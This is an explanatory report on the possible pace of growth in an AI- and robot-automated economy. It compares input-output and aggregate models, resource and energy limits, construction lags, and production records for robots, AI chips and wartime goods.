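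At ten times today's economy, the copper content of ore would fall to nearly 0.15 percent, and mining it would need 3.3 times as much equipment. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals instead of separate grains, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Long before then, manufacturers could switch to aluminum wiring, which is plentiful and already carries most overhead power. Steel matters far more to a growing economy, and iron ore is abundant. Together, realistic increases in metal mining costs lower growth by only about 0.02.

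Oil is a harder limit. About 1.5 trillion barrels remain recoverable, roughly as many as people have already extracted. Building the capital for an economy twice today's size would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels with current methods, and an economy five times today's size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than remains. Natural gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate.

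*The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore also models an economy that replaces fossil fuels with electricity. Using costs projected for 2030, growth at emergency utilization falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Solar without storage gives 0.68, so batteries account for most of the drop in the solar case. A reader of the first post objected that four hours isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

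### Construction lags

The calculations so far assume that a new factory starts producing as soon as its parts exist. In practice, builders commit steel and concrete months or years before a factory produces anything, and this delay greatly slows an economy that would otherwise grow fast.

Suppose each dollar of capital produces k dollars of new capital a year, and every item enters service a fixed time after it leaves the factory. The capital added today then comes from production one lag ago, when the stock was smaller:

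yearly addition to K = k × (K one lag ago)

If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller one lag ago by a factor of e^(−g × lag). Dividing both sides by K gives:

g = k × e^(−g × lag)

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, it is easiest to find by trial and error. With k at 0.79 and a lag of half a year, a guess of 0.59 gives 0.79 × e^(−0.295) = 0.59, which confirms it. The lag raises the doubling time from 10 or 11 months to 14. Erdil and Besiroglu's delay formula gives almost the same answer, 0.61, because it lets delays vary around the same average.

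Lags reduce growth much more when growth is fast. In the first worked example, the $30,000 robot fleet grew at a rate of 8.8 per year and doubled in four weeks. With a half-year lag, the growth rate falls to 2.5 per year and the doubling time rises to more than three months. Doubling the robots' productivity would then raise the growth rate by only a third.

The full model applies separate lags to structures and equipment. A structure's lag is about half its building time, because builders use materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which implies a lag of about three months, but most factories take one to two years. The series uses lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

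| Growth per year | Current utilization | Emergency | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With priced robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With mining capital doubled | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time after all three | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

These figures assume that owners reinvest everything. If they reinvested only half of output, the economy would double about every 20 months, according to Binder.

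The doubled mining capital is supposed to cover both the switch away from fossil fuels and poorer ore. It seems too small for that, since it leaves growth at 0.70, while the series' own estimates for an electrified economy are 0.45 to 0.50. Applying the same lags to those estimates gives growth of roughly 0.40 to 0.44 and a doubling time of 1.6 to 1.7 years. The 1.2-year figure is therefore better read as an estimate for an economy that still burns large amounts of fossil fuel.

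### Getting from today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the two-good example, if an economy started with 80 machines in shops and 20 in steelworks, every new machine would have to go to the steelworks for about eight months to reach that mix. The economy would then have about 150 machines, compared with 187 if it had started with the right mix, and it would stay three months behind.

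The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* solves this problem for the United States with a simplified 71-industry model. An imaginary planner chooses how much each industry produces and where new capital goes, while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Under the turnpike theorem, the best long-run plan for almost any final goal is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay with it for most of the period, and switch to producing the desired goods only near the end.

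Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities take the longest to double, since power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. Everything requires energy, so the series uses the output of utilities to measure the size of the economy.

| Years until utilities reach | Twice today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
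|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, current utilization | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Priced labor, current utilization | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Priced labor, emergency utilization | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These times exclude construction lags. Lags averaging 0.3 to 0.5 years lengthen the first doubling at emergency utilization from 2.4 years to about 4. With a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

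Tearing down unneeded buildings for their parts would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people still use most of them, and houses wouldn't help much in building factories. Robots aren't the main limit in the model either. Their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Real investors would probably be slower than a planner who knows from the first day which industries to expand. They might hesitate, and the first automated construction projects could take longer than later ones. But companies may build many more power plants and machine factories before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

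### Cheap, short-lived equipment

Today's production methods suit an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. The third part of the series is about how fast the economy could grow if industries adapted their methods to cheap machine labor, without inventing anything new.

One change is to build equipment that costs less and wears out sooner. Suppose a durable machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsy one costs $60, lasts five years and does the same work. Multiplying each machine's price by its capital recovery factor gives its yearly cost.

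| Interest rate | Durable machine, $100 | Flimsy machine, $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.51 a year | $13.86 a year |
| 100% | $100.00 a year | $61.94 a year |

At 5 percent interest, the durable machine costs less than half as much to use as the flimsy one. In an economy that doubles every year, money invested in a machine could have doubled elsewhere in a year, so the appropriate interest rate is about 100 percent, and at that rate the flimsy machine is 38 percent cheaper to use. The economy would grow about a billionfold over the durable machine's 30-year life, so the machine would do nearly all its work after it had become a negligible part of the capital stock.

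It is uncertain how much cheaper equipment could become. A foundation has to bear its load however long the owner wants it to last, and a power cable has to carry its current. The series sets a limit on the cost reduction for each type of equipment, and with those limits growth rises from 0.68 to nearly 0.85. About half of the gain comes from buildings. But Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supplied the limits as engineering judgments, and no measurements support them.

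Three other changes have somewhat better evidence. An automated firm doesn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. AI managers could bring average factories closer to the best ones. And industries could replace some machinery with robot labor, which would cost about 8 percent of today's wages.

Older production methods provide a separate test of that last change. The von Neumann rate with free labor has more than halved since 1947 because companies spent decades replacing workers with machines. The series lets producers choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for up to 97 comparable goods, such as aluminum and electricity. They must use all the inputs from the year they choose, so smelting aluminum with the 1972 method also requires 1972 construction and legal services.

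The next table shows growth at emergency utilization, with priced labor and the shortest plausible construction lags.

| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, short-lived equipment and more labor | 1.28–1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without offices | 1.12 | 7 months |
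| Older methods for all 97 goods, without offices, with better management and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

The central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower end is much better supported, because using only the most comparable goods and leaving out offices and similar costs is enough to give a rate of 1.12.

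The whole range leaves out the cost of depletion and of a cleaner energy supply. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates growth, excluding offices and construction lags, at 1.15 a year with today's energy sources but only 0.48 with utility-scale solar power. In the solar case, solar power plants take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, far longer than any other industry.

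Short-lived equipment could change this most. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, but most of their material is there to protect them outdoors for decades. The series describes a system with panels, wiring and batteries designed to last one year. With 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days, and it could double in about 16 days after allowing for factories and supply delays. The design depends on perovskite solar cells, a thin and light type that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so a calculation that assumes fixed technology excludes it. The design also covers only energy, and other industries would still limit growth to about 1.5 a year even if energy were free.

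### Objections and replies

Production methods from 2017 may describe a future robot economy poorly. Binder replies that using these methods makes the estimate conservative, because companies chose them to save expensive human labor and would choose methods that allow faster growth if labor were cheap. Another weakness is that the model has the economy make everything itself, using American methods even for goods that Americans mostly import. Results for other rich countries are similar, which suggests that this doesn't matter much.

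Prices by themselves cause no error, although a second complaint about the tables is that they record dollars while growth depends on tons and kilowatt-hours. In the two-good example, suppose steel costs $100 a ton and a machine costs $5,000. Each dollar of machines then uses 20 cents of steel, and each dollar of yearly steel output needs $2.50 of machines, so making the steel for a dollar of machines each year requires 50 cents of machines. If the price of steel doubles, the first two figures become 40 cents and $1.25, and their product is still 50 cents.

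The study's use of averages is a bigger problem than prices. BEA reports capital for only about 70 broad industries, so the study gives each of its 398 industries the average for its group. An industry that needs much more capital than its group average will look too easy to expand. However, the less detailed models give slightly lower growth rates for the United States, at 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.57 with 71, compared with 0.61 with 398.

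The growth estimate may also be too high because BEA values existing equipment after depreciation, while a growing economy has to buy it new. As with Whelan's lightbulbs, an old machine may be worth half its original price and still do all its original work. If copying the economy's capital cost 1.5 times its recorded value, a ratio chosen only for illustration, and the new equipment lost no capacity in its first years, growth with free labor at current utilization would fall from 0.61 to about 0.46.

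The estimated growth gains from replacing machinery with labor are even less certain, because they extrapolate from small changes in wages, and Binder warns against taking them too seriously. The historical tables are better evidence because factories actually used the older methods, but they cover only a quarter of the industries. The 1.2-year doubling time does not depend on such substitution, because it is calculated with every production method held fixed.

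Some economists object to any model in which output rises in proportion to capital. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that if returns to capital diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows to an ordinary pace. It criticizes the aggregate models, including Erdil and Besiroglu's, but Binder's model also assumes that doubling every input doubles output. Natural resources are the clearest exception, since nobody can manufacture new ore deposits. Binder's tests with higher mining costs show how much this could matter. Even if mining needed 20 times as much capital, growth would be 0.17 a year, a doubling time of about four years.

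None of the calculations covers the development of capable robots. Binder, commenting as djbinder, says he assumes that researchers have already developed AI and robot workers, and that running them takes about as much computing as the human brain. He accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, but doubts they would stay that high for long. In the same discussion, readers asked whether chip production could expand fast enough. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Grilo thinks the series shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

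## Production records of robots and computing capacity

The doubling times calculated for an automated economy range from about four months to several years. Nobody can check them directly because no economy has been fully automated. The closest evidence is how fast manufacturers have increased their output of robots and AI chips, and of other goods in wartime.

### Robot output in 2025

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast yearly production grew from 2022 to 2025.

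| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid figure is weaker evidence for very fast growth than it appears, because it starts from a tiny base. Going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Demand for robots for research and marketing is also a poor guide to how many employers would buy to do work. If each robot replaces 0.15 workers, as estimated from current trials, all the humanoids made in 2025 could replace about 2,400 people. If the trend continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, an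 extrapolation that Denain and Rivière consider much more speculative than their others.

They still give the trend some weight because humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other goods did at a similar stage, and manufacturers have so far invested little in automated production lines.

Quadruped robots are a better guide because customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance, although steep price cuts also helped sales. Production of robotic arms grows by only about 9 percent a year. But it sped up in the 2010s when China expanded its factories, so growth in a mature industry can pick up again.

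### Chips, spending and speed

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips sold.

By this measure, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026). It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate was higher, at 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months), because its trend started in 2022 and included the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence isn't statistically significant and that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

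The data behind the January estimate make it possible to separate the number of chips from their price and speed. The table compares the first nine months of 2025 with the same months of 2024.

| Measure | Change in one year |
|---|---|
| Chips sold | about 1.25 times |
| Spending on chips | about 1.8 times |
| Computing power sold | about 2.8 times |
| Average speed per chip | about 2.2 times |
| Computing power per dollar | about 1.5 times |

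Companies bought about a quarter more chips, but the average chip was more than twice as fast, mainly because Nvidia's B200 and B300 were replacing the H100. Physical equipment grew somewhat more than the number of chips, since a B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100.

Longer records show a similar split between growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen an average of 49 percent a year since 2023, although it barely changed until mid-2024. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, the yearly growth factor that Juniewicz and You found.

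A growth model with fixed technology should leave out gains in performance per dollar. Spending rises by 70 percent a year, so it doubles every 1.3 years. Calculated doubling times should be compared with this figure rather than with nine months, which includes those gains. Li's measure of how many AI agents the same industry's chips can run grew 4.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of about five and a half months.

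Chip shipments can also jump quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second, according to Venkat Somala and Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The total computing power shipped doubled. These figures cover one supplier in one quarter, so they are weak evidence of the long-run trend.

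Supplies of high-bandwidth memory and a key type of advanced chip packaging limited AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used around 90 percent of the world's supply of both, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced production of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. AI companies could therefore get more dies by outbidding phone and computer makers, but getting more memory and packaging required new factories.

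### Growth in production and growth in the stock

Most of these figures describe how fast yearly production grows, while growth models calculate how fast the stock of machines grows. The two rates can differ widely.

Suppose factories doubled their output of industrial robots every year, starting from the 600,000 installed in 2025. About 5 million were in use at the end of 2025. The table assumes 200,000 robots retire each year, about as many as IFR removed from its count in 2025.

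| Year | Robots made | Robots in use at year-end | Growth in robots in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2 million | 6.0 million | 20% |
| 2027 | 2.4 million | 8.2 million | 37% |
| 2028 | 4.8 million | 12.8 million | 56% |
| 2029 | 9.6 million | 22.2 million | 73% |

Production grows by 100 percent in 2026, but the stock of robots available for work grows by only 20 percent. The two rates converge as new robots come to outnumber old ones. If production then stayed at 9.6 million in 2030, the stock would still grow by 42 percent.

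In AI computing, by contrast, the stock has grown faster than annual production. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 6.7 million a year earlier and additions of about 13.3 million during the year. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, slowly approaching the growth rate of production. In January, Epoch blurred the distinction between stock and production by describing 3.3-fold growth in quarterly sales as growth in total available capacity.

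These totals count chips sold, including some that were not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, but this has little effect on the total, since chips sold before 2024 make up only about 9 percent of it by the same arithmetic.

The latest doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. This is the record most comparable to a calculated doubling time, such as the year or so that Forethought calculates for robots that build more robots. At the 9 percent growth that IFR reports for 2025, the next doubling of industrial robots would take eight years.

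### How sudden demand has changed production

Past growth in robot production reflects what today's robots can do. If robots became able to do most manual work, demand would jump, so Denain and Rivière looked at cases where war suddenly increased demand for a complex product. The last column converts their growth figures into doubling times.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
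|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 2.5 years |

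Synthetic rubber production grew fastest, but like humanoid production it started from almost nothing, and the industry still took four years to build. The drone figure looks too low for the small attack drones it is supposed to cover, since their makers went from artisan workshops to over 2 million drones a year. It is close to the growth rate of total drone production and may describe that instead.

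Denain and Rivière set aside these two extremes and conclude that a surge in demand multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. For example, production of quadruped robots now grows 2.3-fold a year, and a surge would raise that to 3.2- to 5-fold. Production would then double every five to eight months instead of every 10. Production of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

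These ranges are rough. The cases include only products whose output surged, so they leave out any urgent efforts that failed. Wartime governments could also order car makers to build tanks and planes, a power that robot companies lack. But a robot that could do most manual work might attract far more money than any of these products did.

### Factories and gearboxes

Output can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited funding, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Converting an existing car plant is the quickest option in the West, at six to ten months.

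One estimate of how many factories would be needed is based on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant that Agility Robotics built for its Digit humanoids, with a target of 10,000 robots a year. If RoboFab reached 60 percent of that target, making 10 million humanoids a year at the same output per square foot would take about 110 million square feet of factories, as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

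RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so this estimate depends on the plant producing at least 12 times what it does now. The estimate is still plausible because car factories make about as many vehicles per square foot.

Most humanoid robot parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The main exception is precision gearboxes. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Each robot also needs four cycloidal gearboxes, which are common in elbows, and the world makes 2 million of those a year, so the limit is the same. The real limit is lower because other machines use these gearboxes too.

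Half a million humanoids is about 30 times the 2025 output. At the current pace of growth, production would reach that limit in about two and a half years. Dexterous hands could lower the limit. If they tripled the number of gearboxes per robot, and all the extra gearboxes were the compact strain wave type used in wrists and fingers, current supply would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids.

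Gearbox makers can expand, however, because their parts need only micrometer accuracy, compared with nanometers for computer chips, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to reach at least four times its current level by 2030 under existing plans, and 10 to 30 times if demand surges. The current supply of torque sensors and precision position sensors would then limit production to about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

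The projection for 2030 assumes that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. In this projection, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later. Output of 5 to 10 million a year is plausible if gearbox makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule, while anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Applying the wartime growth rates alone gives 10 to 30 million, but that ignores factory construction, which would take up much of 2028.

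To reach 5 to 10 million by 2030, humanoid robot production would have to double every seven or eight months from 2025. That pace seems physically possible in the robot industry's first years of rapid growth, even with human workers and managers.

### Growth paid for by the rest of the economy

All of these industries drew on the rest of the economy, as solar panels and smartphones did in their boom years. US tank and plane makers took over car factories that already had steel, electricity and trained workers. Even making 10 million humanoids a year would need at most about 160,000 construction and factory workers, not counting those at suppliers. A self-reproducing economy would have no outside help, so the speed of a wartime surge doesn't show that such an economy could grow as fast.

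The growth in AI computing depends even more on outside money. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and finds that this spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion. If spending kept rising by 70 percent a year and world output stayed constant, the two would be equal in less than nine years. Spending can therefore keep growing this fast for long only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

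Production records could also understate how fast a robot economy would grow. Denain and Rivière assume that people build and run the factories, and mostly leave out robots that help make more robots. They expect such robots to shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production, once large numbers are at work.

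## How much each contested input changes the doubling time

Published doubling times differ partly because the models use different inputs and partly because the models themselves differ. Running every model on the same inputs separates the two effects.

### The same inputs in three models

The central case assumes a $30,000 robot that does the work of four people, plus $3,300 of computing per worker. If every worker needs a robot body, a worker-equivalent costs $10,800. The case also assumes that machines lose 10 percent a year to wear, new equipment starts work at once, and owners reinvest everything.

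The one-capital rule also needs a value for the work. At $60,000 a year per worker, ignoring running costs, it becomes:

growth = $60,000 ÷ c − depreciation

Here c is the capital cost per worker-equivalent. The cost threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu derived can be rewritten in a similar form:

growth + depreciation = 0.3 × s × ($150,000 ÷ c)^0.7

The left side is gross growth (growth before subtracting wear), and s is the savings share. If AI workers and other capital wear out at different rates, the paper weights their rates by 0.7 and 0.3 respectively.

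The input-output results come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* and assume factories run at emergency utilization. Binder published results for free machine labor, for the central costs, and for robots and computing both at ten times those costs. He didn't vary robots and computing separately, so the table gives a range where his results give only upper and lower bounds.

| Change from the central case | One-capital rule (months to double) | Erdil and Besiroglu (months) | Input-output (months) |
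|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 4.6 | 10.5 |
| Computing at $330 per worker | 1.1 | 3.7 | 9.8–10.5 |
| Computing at $33,000 per worker | 6.0 | 12.8 | 10.5–18 |
| Robot at $10,000 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 9.8–10.5 |
| Robot at $300,000 | 12.5 | 22 | 10.5–18 |
| Robot and computing both at ten times the cost | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Machine workers lose 5% a year | 1.5 | 4.6 | no answer |
| Machine workers lose 33% a year | 1.6 | 5.1 | no answer |
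| Robots and computers work one shift | 6.6 | 13.7 | 10.5–18 |
| Factories keep their current hours | no answer | no answer | 15 |
| Factories run nonstop | no answer | no answer | 6.6 |
| Three-month construction lag | 3.1 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| Six-month construction lag | 4.2 | 8.1 | 14.3 |

The one-capital rule gives the fastest growth in most rows because it leaves out factories, mines and power plants. It matches the input-output result at ten times the cost only by coincidence.

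Utilization in the table means either how many shifts a robot works or how many hours factories run. A robot that works one shift instead of four costs four times as much per worker, which matters a great deal in the first two models. Factory hours matter more in the input-output model, where going from current hours to nonstop running cuts the doubling time by more than half. Erdil and Besiroglu's model has no input for factory hours, but doubling them would be like doubling the stock of other capital, which would raise gross growth by 23 percent.

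Construction lags narrow the gap between the two models' growth rates. Without a lag, the one-capital economy doubles seven times as fast as the input-output economy, but with a six-month lag it doubles only about three times as fast. The lag slows the one-capital economy more because its capital takes only about two months to reproduce itself, compared with 15 months in the input-output economy. When the average delay equals the time capital takes to reproduce itself, growth falls to about 62 percent of its undelayed rate, according to the appendix on delays in Erdil and Besiroglu.

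A delay in equipment slows growth at least as much as an equal delay in factory construction. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a six-month lag lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.68 a year if it affects only structures, and to 0.64 if it affects only equipment. A two-year lag for structures lowers it to 0.49. At today's interest rates, waiting two years adds about 10 percent to the cost of a building. In an economy growing at 0.49 a year, the same materials could have grown 2.7-fold over those two years.

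### Why the models respond differently to the cost of machine workers

In the model Erdil and Besiroglu use, a tenfold rise in c cuts gross growth to a fifth. In the input-output model, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.46.

The fastest-growing economy in the Erdil and Besiroglu model spends 70 percent of its investment on workers, whatever they cost. If the price of a worker rises tenfold, the same investment buys a tenth as many. Each worker then has ten times as much other capital, which doubles what the worker produces, so the investment yields a fifth as much output as before.

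In the input-output model, production methods stay fixed, so a ton of steel takes the same furnaces, ore and hours of work whatever they cost. Machine workers are about 5 percent of the capital in the central case, so a tenfold rise in their cost increases the total capital needed by a little under half.

The cost of machine workers has a roughly additive effect on the doubling time. With free labor, the economy doubles in 9.8 months, and machine workers at central costs add 0.7 months. Adding ten times that, or 7 months, gives about 17 months, close to the published 18.

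Based on current trials, a humanoid costs about $840,000 per worker it replaces, far more than the robots in the published cases. If robots account for two-thirds of the 0.7 months, as their share of the cost suggests, the same calculation gives a rough estimate that robots at that price would lengthen the doubling time to more than five years. Machine labor costs therefore have little effect on the input-output result only if robots become cheap enough for mass use.

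Real industries can replace some machinery with labor, so the true response to labor costs probably lies between the two models.

### Why growth above 4 a year is not credible

An AI desk worker needs no robot body. If each worker needs $3,300 of computing and there is full reinvestment, the Erdil and Besiroglu formula gives a growth rate of about 4.2 per year after subtracting 10 percent depreciation, so the economy would double every two months.

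At that cost, the best split of investment gives each worker only $1,400 of other capital, far less than the already implausible $6,400 for a worker that costs $15,000. Each worker would still produce about $20,600 a year, so the economy would have 7 cents of other capital per dollar of yearly output, compared with $3.50 in the US in 2019.

This reduction of about 98 percent is far larger than any observed when labor replaced machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also includes a version in which industries can replace machinery with cheap robot labor. Even in that version, only about half of the industries cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half.

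A worker that consists only of computing can't pour concrete or assemble a turbine, but the formula treats it as a full substitute for people who do. Adding a $30,000 robot body lowers the growth rate from 4.2 to 1.8 per year. Without the robot body, a six-month construction lag would lower it from 4.2 to 1.7.

### When chip lifetime matters

If one kind of equipment wears out faster, growth falls by roughly the increase in its depreciation rate times its share of the capital stock. For example, if chips lose 33 percent of their value a year instead of 10 percent, growth falls by 23 percentage points in an economy whose capital is all computing, and by about half a point in one where computing is 2 percent of capital.

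The next table applies this to four cases, with other capital losing 10 percent a year in the Erdil and Besiroglu cases.

| Case | Computing's share of capital | Yearly growth if chips lose 10% | Yearly growth if chips lose 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers that earn 31 cents a year per dollar | 100% | 0.21 | slightly negative |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, $3,300 of computing per desk worker | 70% | 4.2 | 4.1 |
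| Erdil and Besiroglu, $330,000 per desk worker | 70% | 0.07 | negative |
| Input-output, central costs | about 1.5% | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Chip lifetime is decisive only when computing is a large share of the capital and the return on that capital is modest. Both are true of data centers that earn today's rents, which explains why investors argue so much about chip lifetime. Both would also be true if a worker needed 10^17 FLOP/s, at the top of Carlsmith's main range. Computing would then make up about 60 percent of the capital even with fixed production methods.

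The same rule gives a rough estimate where the input-output column of the first table has no figure. If robots and chips both depreciated by 33 percent a year, the doubling time would rise only slightly, from 10.5 months to about 10.7.

### Would prices hold during a rush to build?

All three calculations treat the cost of a machine worker as fixed, although a rush to build could raise it. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarizes the Erdil and Besiroglu paper, acknowledges this possibility.

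Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. He adds that higher prices would make it profitable to run idle factories, and that more people might take factory jobs during the boom. In the input-output model, busier factories could easily shorten the doubling time by more than costlier robots lengthen it. Raising factories from current to emergency utilization cuts the doubling time by more than four months, while doubling the cost of machine workers adds less than one month.

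Whether a price increase slows long-run growth depends on its cause. If chips are scarce, the higher price gives producers extra profit, which they can reinvest and which fades as new capacity opens. But if each chip takes more equipment, energy or labor to make, the higher cost lasts.

The cost of the plant that makes an AI chip is a small part of the chip's price. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that about $6 billion of depreciation on TSMC's plants and equipment would support $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. If those plants and equipment cost three times as much, the extra $12 billion of depreciation would equal only 6 percent of that revenue. The estimate leaves out TSMC's materials and wages, and the factories that make memory, so the full resource cost is higher.

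Chip making itself still requires heavy investment. An advanced plant costs more than $10 billion, and TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on capital, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). Both findings can be true because TSMC receives only a small part of what customers pay for Nvidia's products.

Chip prices may not return to their old level once the shortage ends, so modelers shouldn't assume that they will. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that rising prices have become the main source of growth in the chip market, which is growing by only 11 percent in constant dollars. It attributes the increases partly to the shortage and partly to lasting changes, including the end of Moore's law (the long trend toward more transistors per chip).

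Long waiting times can be misleading in the same way. Buyers may wait years for a power transformer, but making one takes about three months, and they spend the rest of the time in a queue. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore uses production times rather than delivery times for its lags. Production times are right for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, but a company that needs a transformer during the boom still has to queue.

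### The dispute over chip production

Chips are the hardest case for the view that shortages are temporary. A commenter on the first post of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck, because doubling it every year with current technology might be difficult. The commenter still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even under pessimistic cost estimates, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. He distinguished between how fast today's industries can grow and how fast an economy already arranged for growth could expand. Someone replying to him questioned whether more spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that the bottleneck might appear only after several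 doublings. Another commenter thought that older kinds of chips would be much easier to scale up than the most advanced ones.

An engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States makes a much more pessimistic forecast in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. Production capacity for advanced chips is projected to grow by 14 percent a year. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, along with capable humanoid robots, would raise that growth rate to only about 17 or 18 percent over the following two to three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of about five.

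The argument rests on stages that more intelligence can't easily shorten. A new plant takes two to four years to build. A batch of silicon wafers can take months to pass through thousands of processing steps, and engineers need many batches to find out why chips fail, which has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced chips. Robots would add little inside the plants, which already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs.

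These time limits are better evidence than the growth forecast, which the engineer calls a guess. The forecast also covers only the first few years, when the supply of chip-making machines can't change much, so it doesn't rule out faster growth once robots have built more factories for those machines and their parts.

AI computing could also grow more at first than total chip capacity suggests. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* notes that AI chips use only a small part of the industry's manufacturing capacity. If AI used all of the most advanced processor production, instead of 12 percent as in 2025, AI processor output could rise about eightfold, or three doublings, without a new processor plant. Memory and packaging have no such reserve because AI chips already used almost all of that capacity.

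Long construction times don't by themselves prevent fast growth. A reader of Forethought's research note objected that new mines take years to open. The reply was that an economy doubling every year could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. Chip plants could follow the same pattern. Even if the wait made all computing eight times as expensive, the input-output doubling time would rise only from 10.5 months to about 12, assuming computing accounts for a third of the cost of machine workers.

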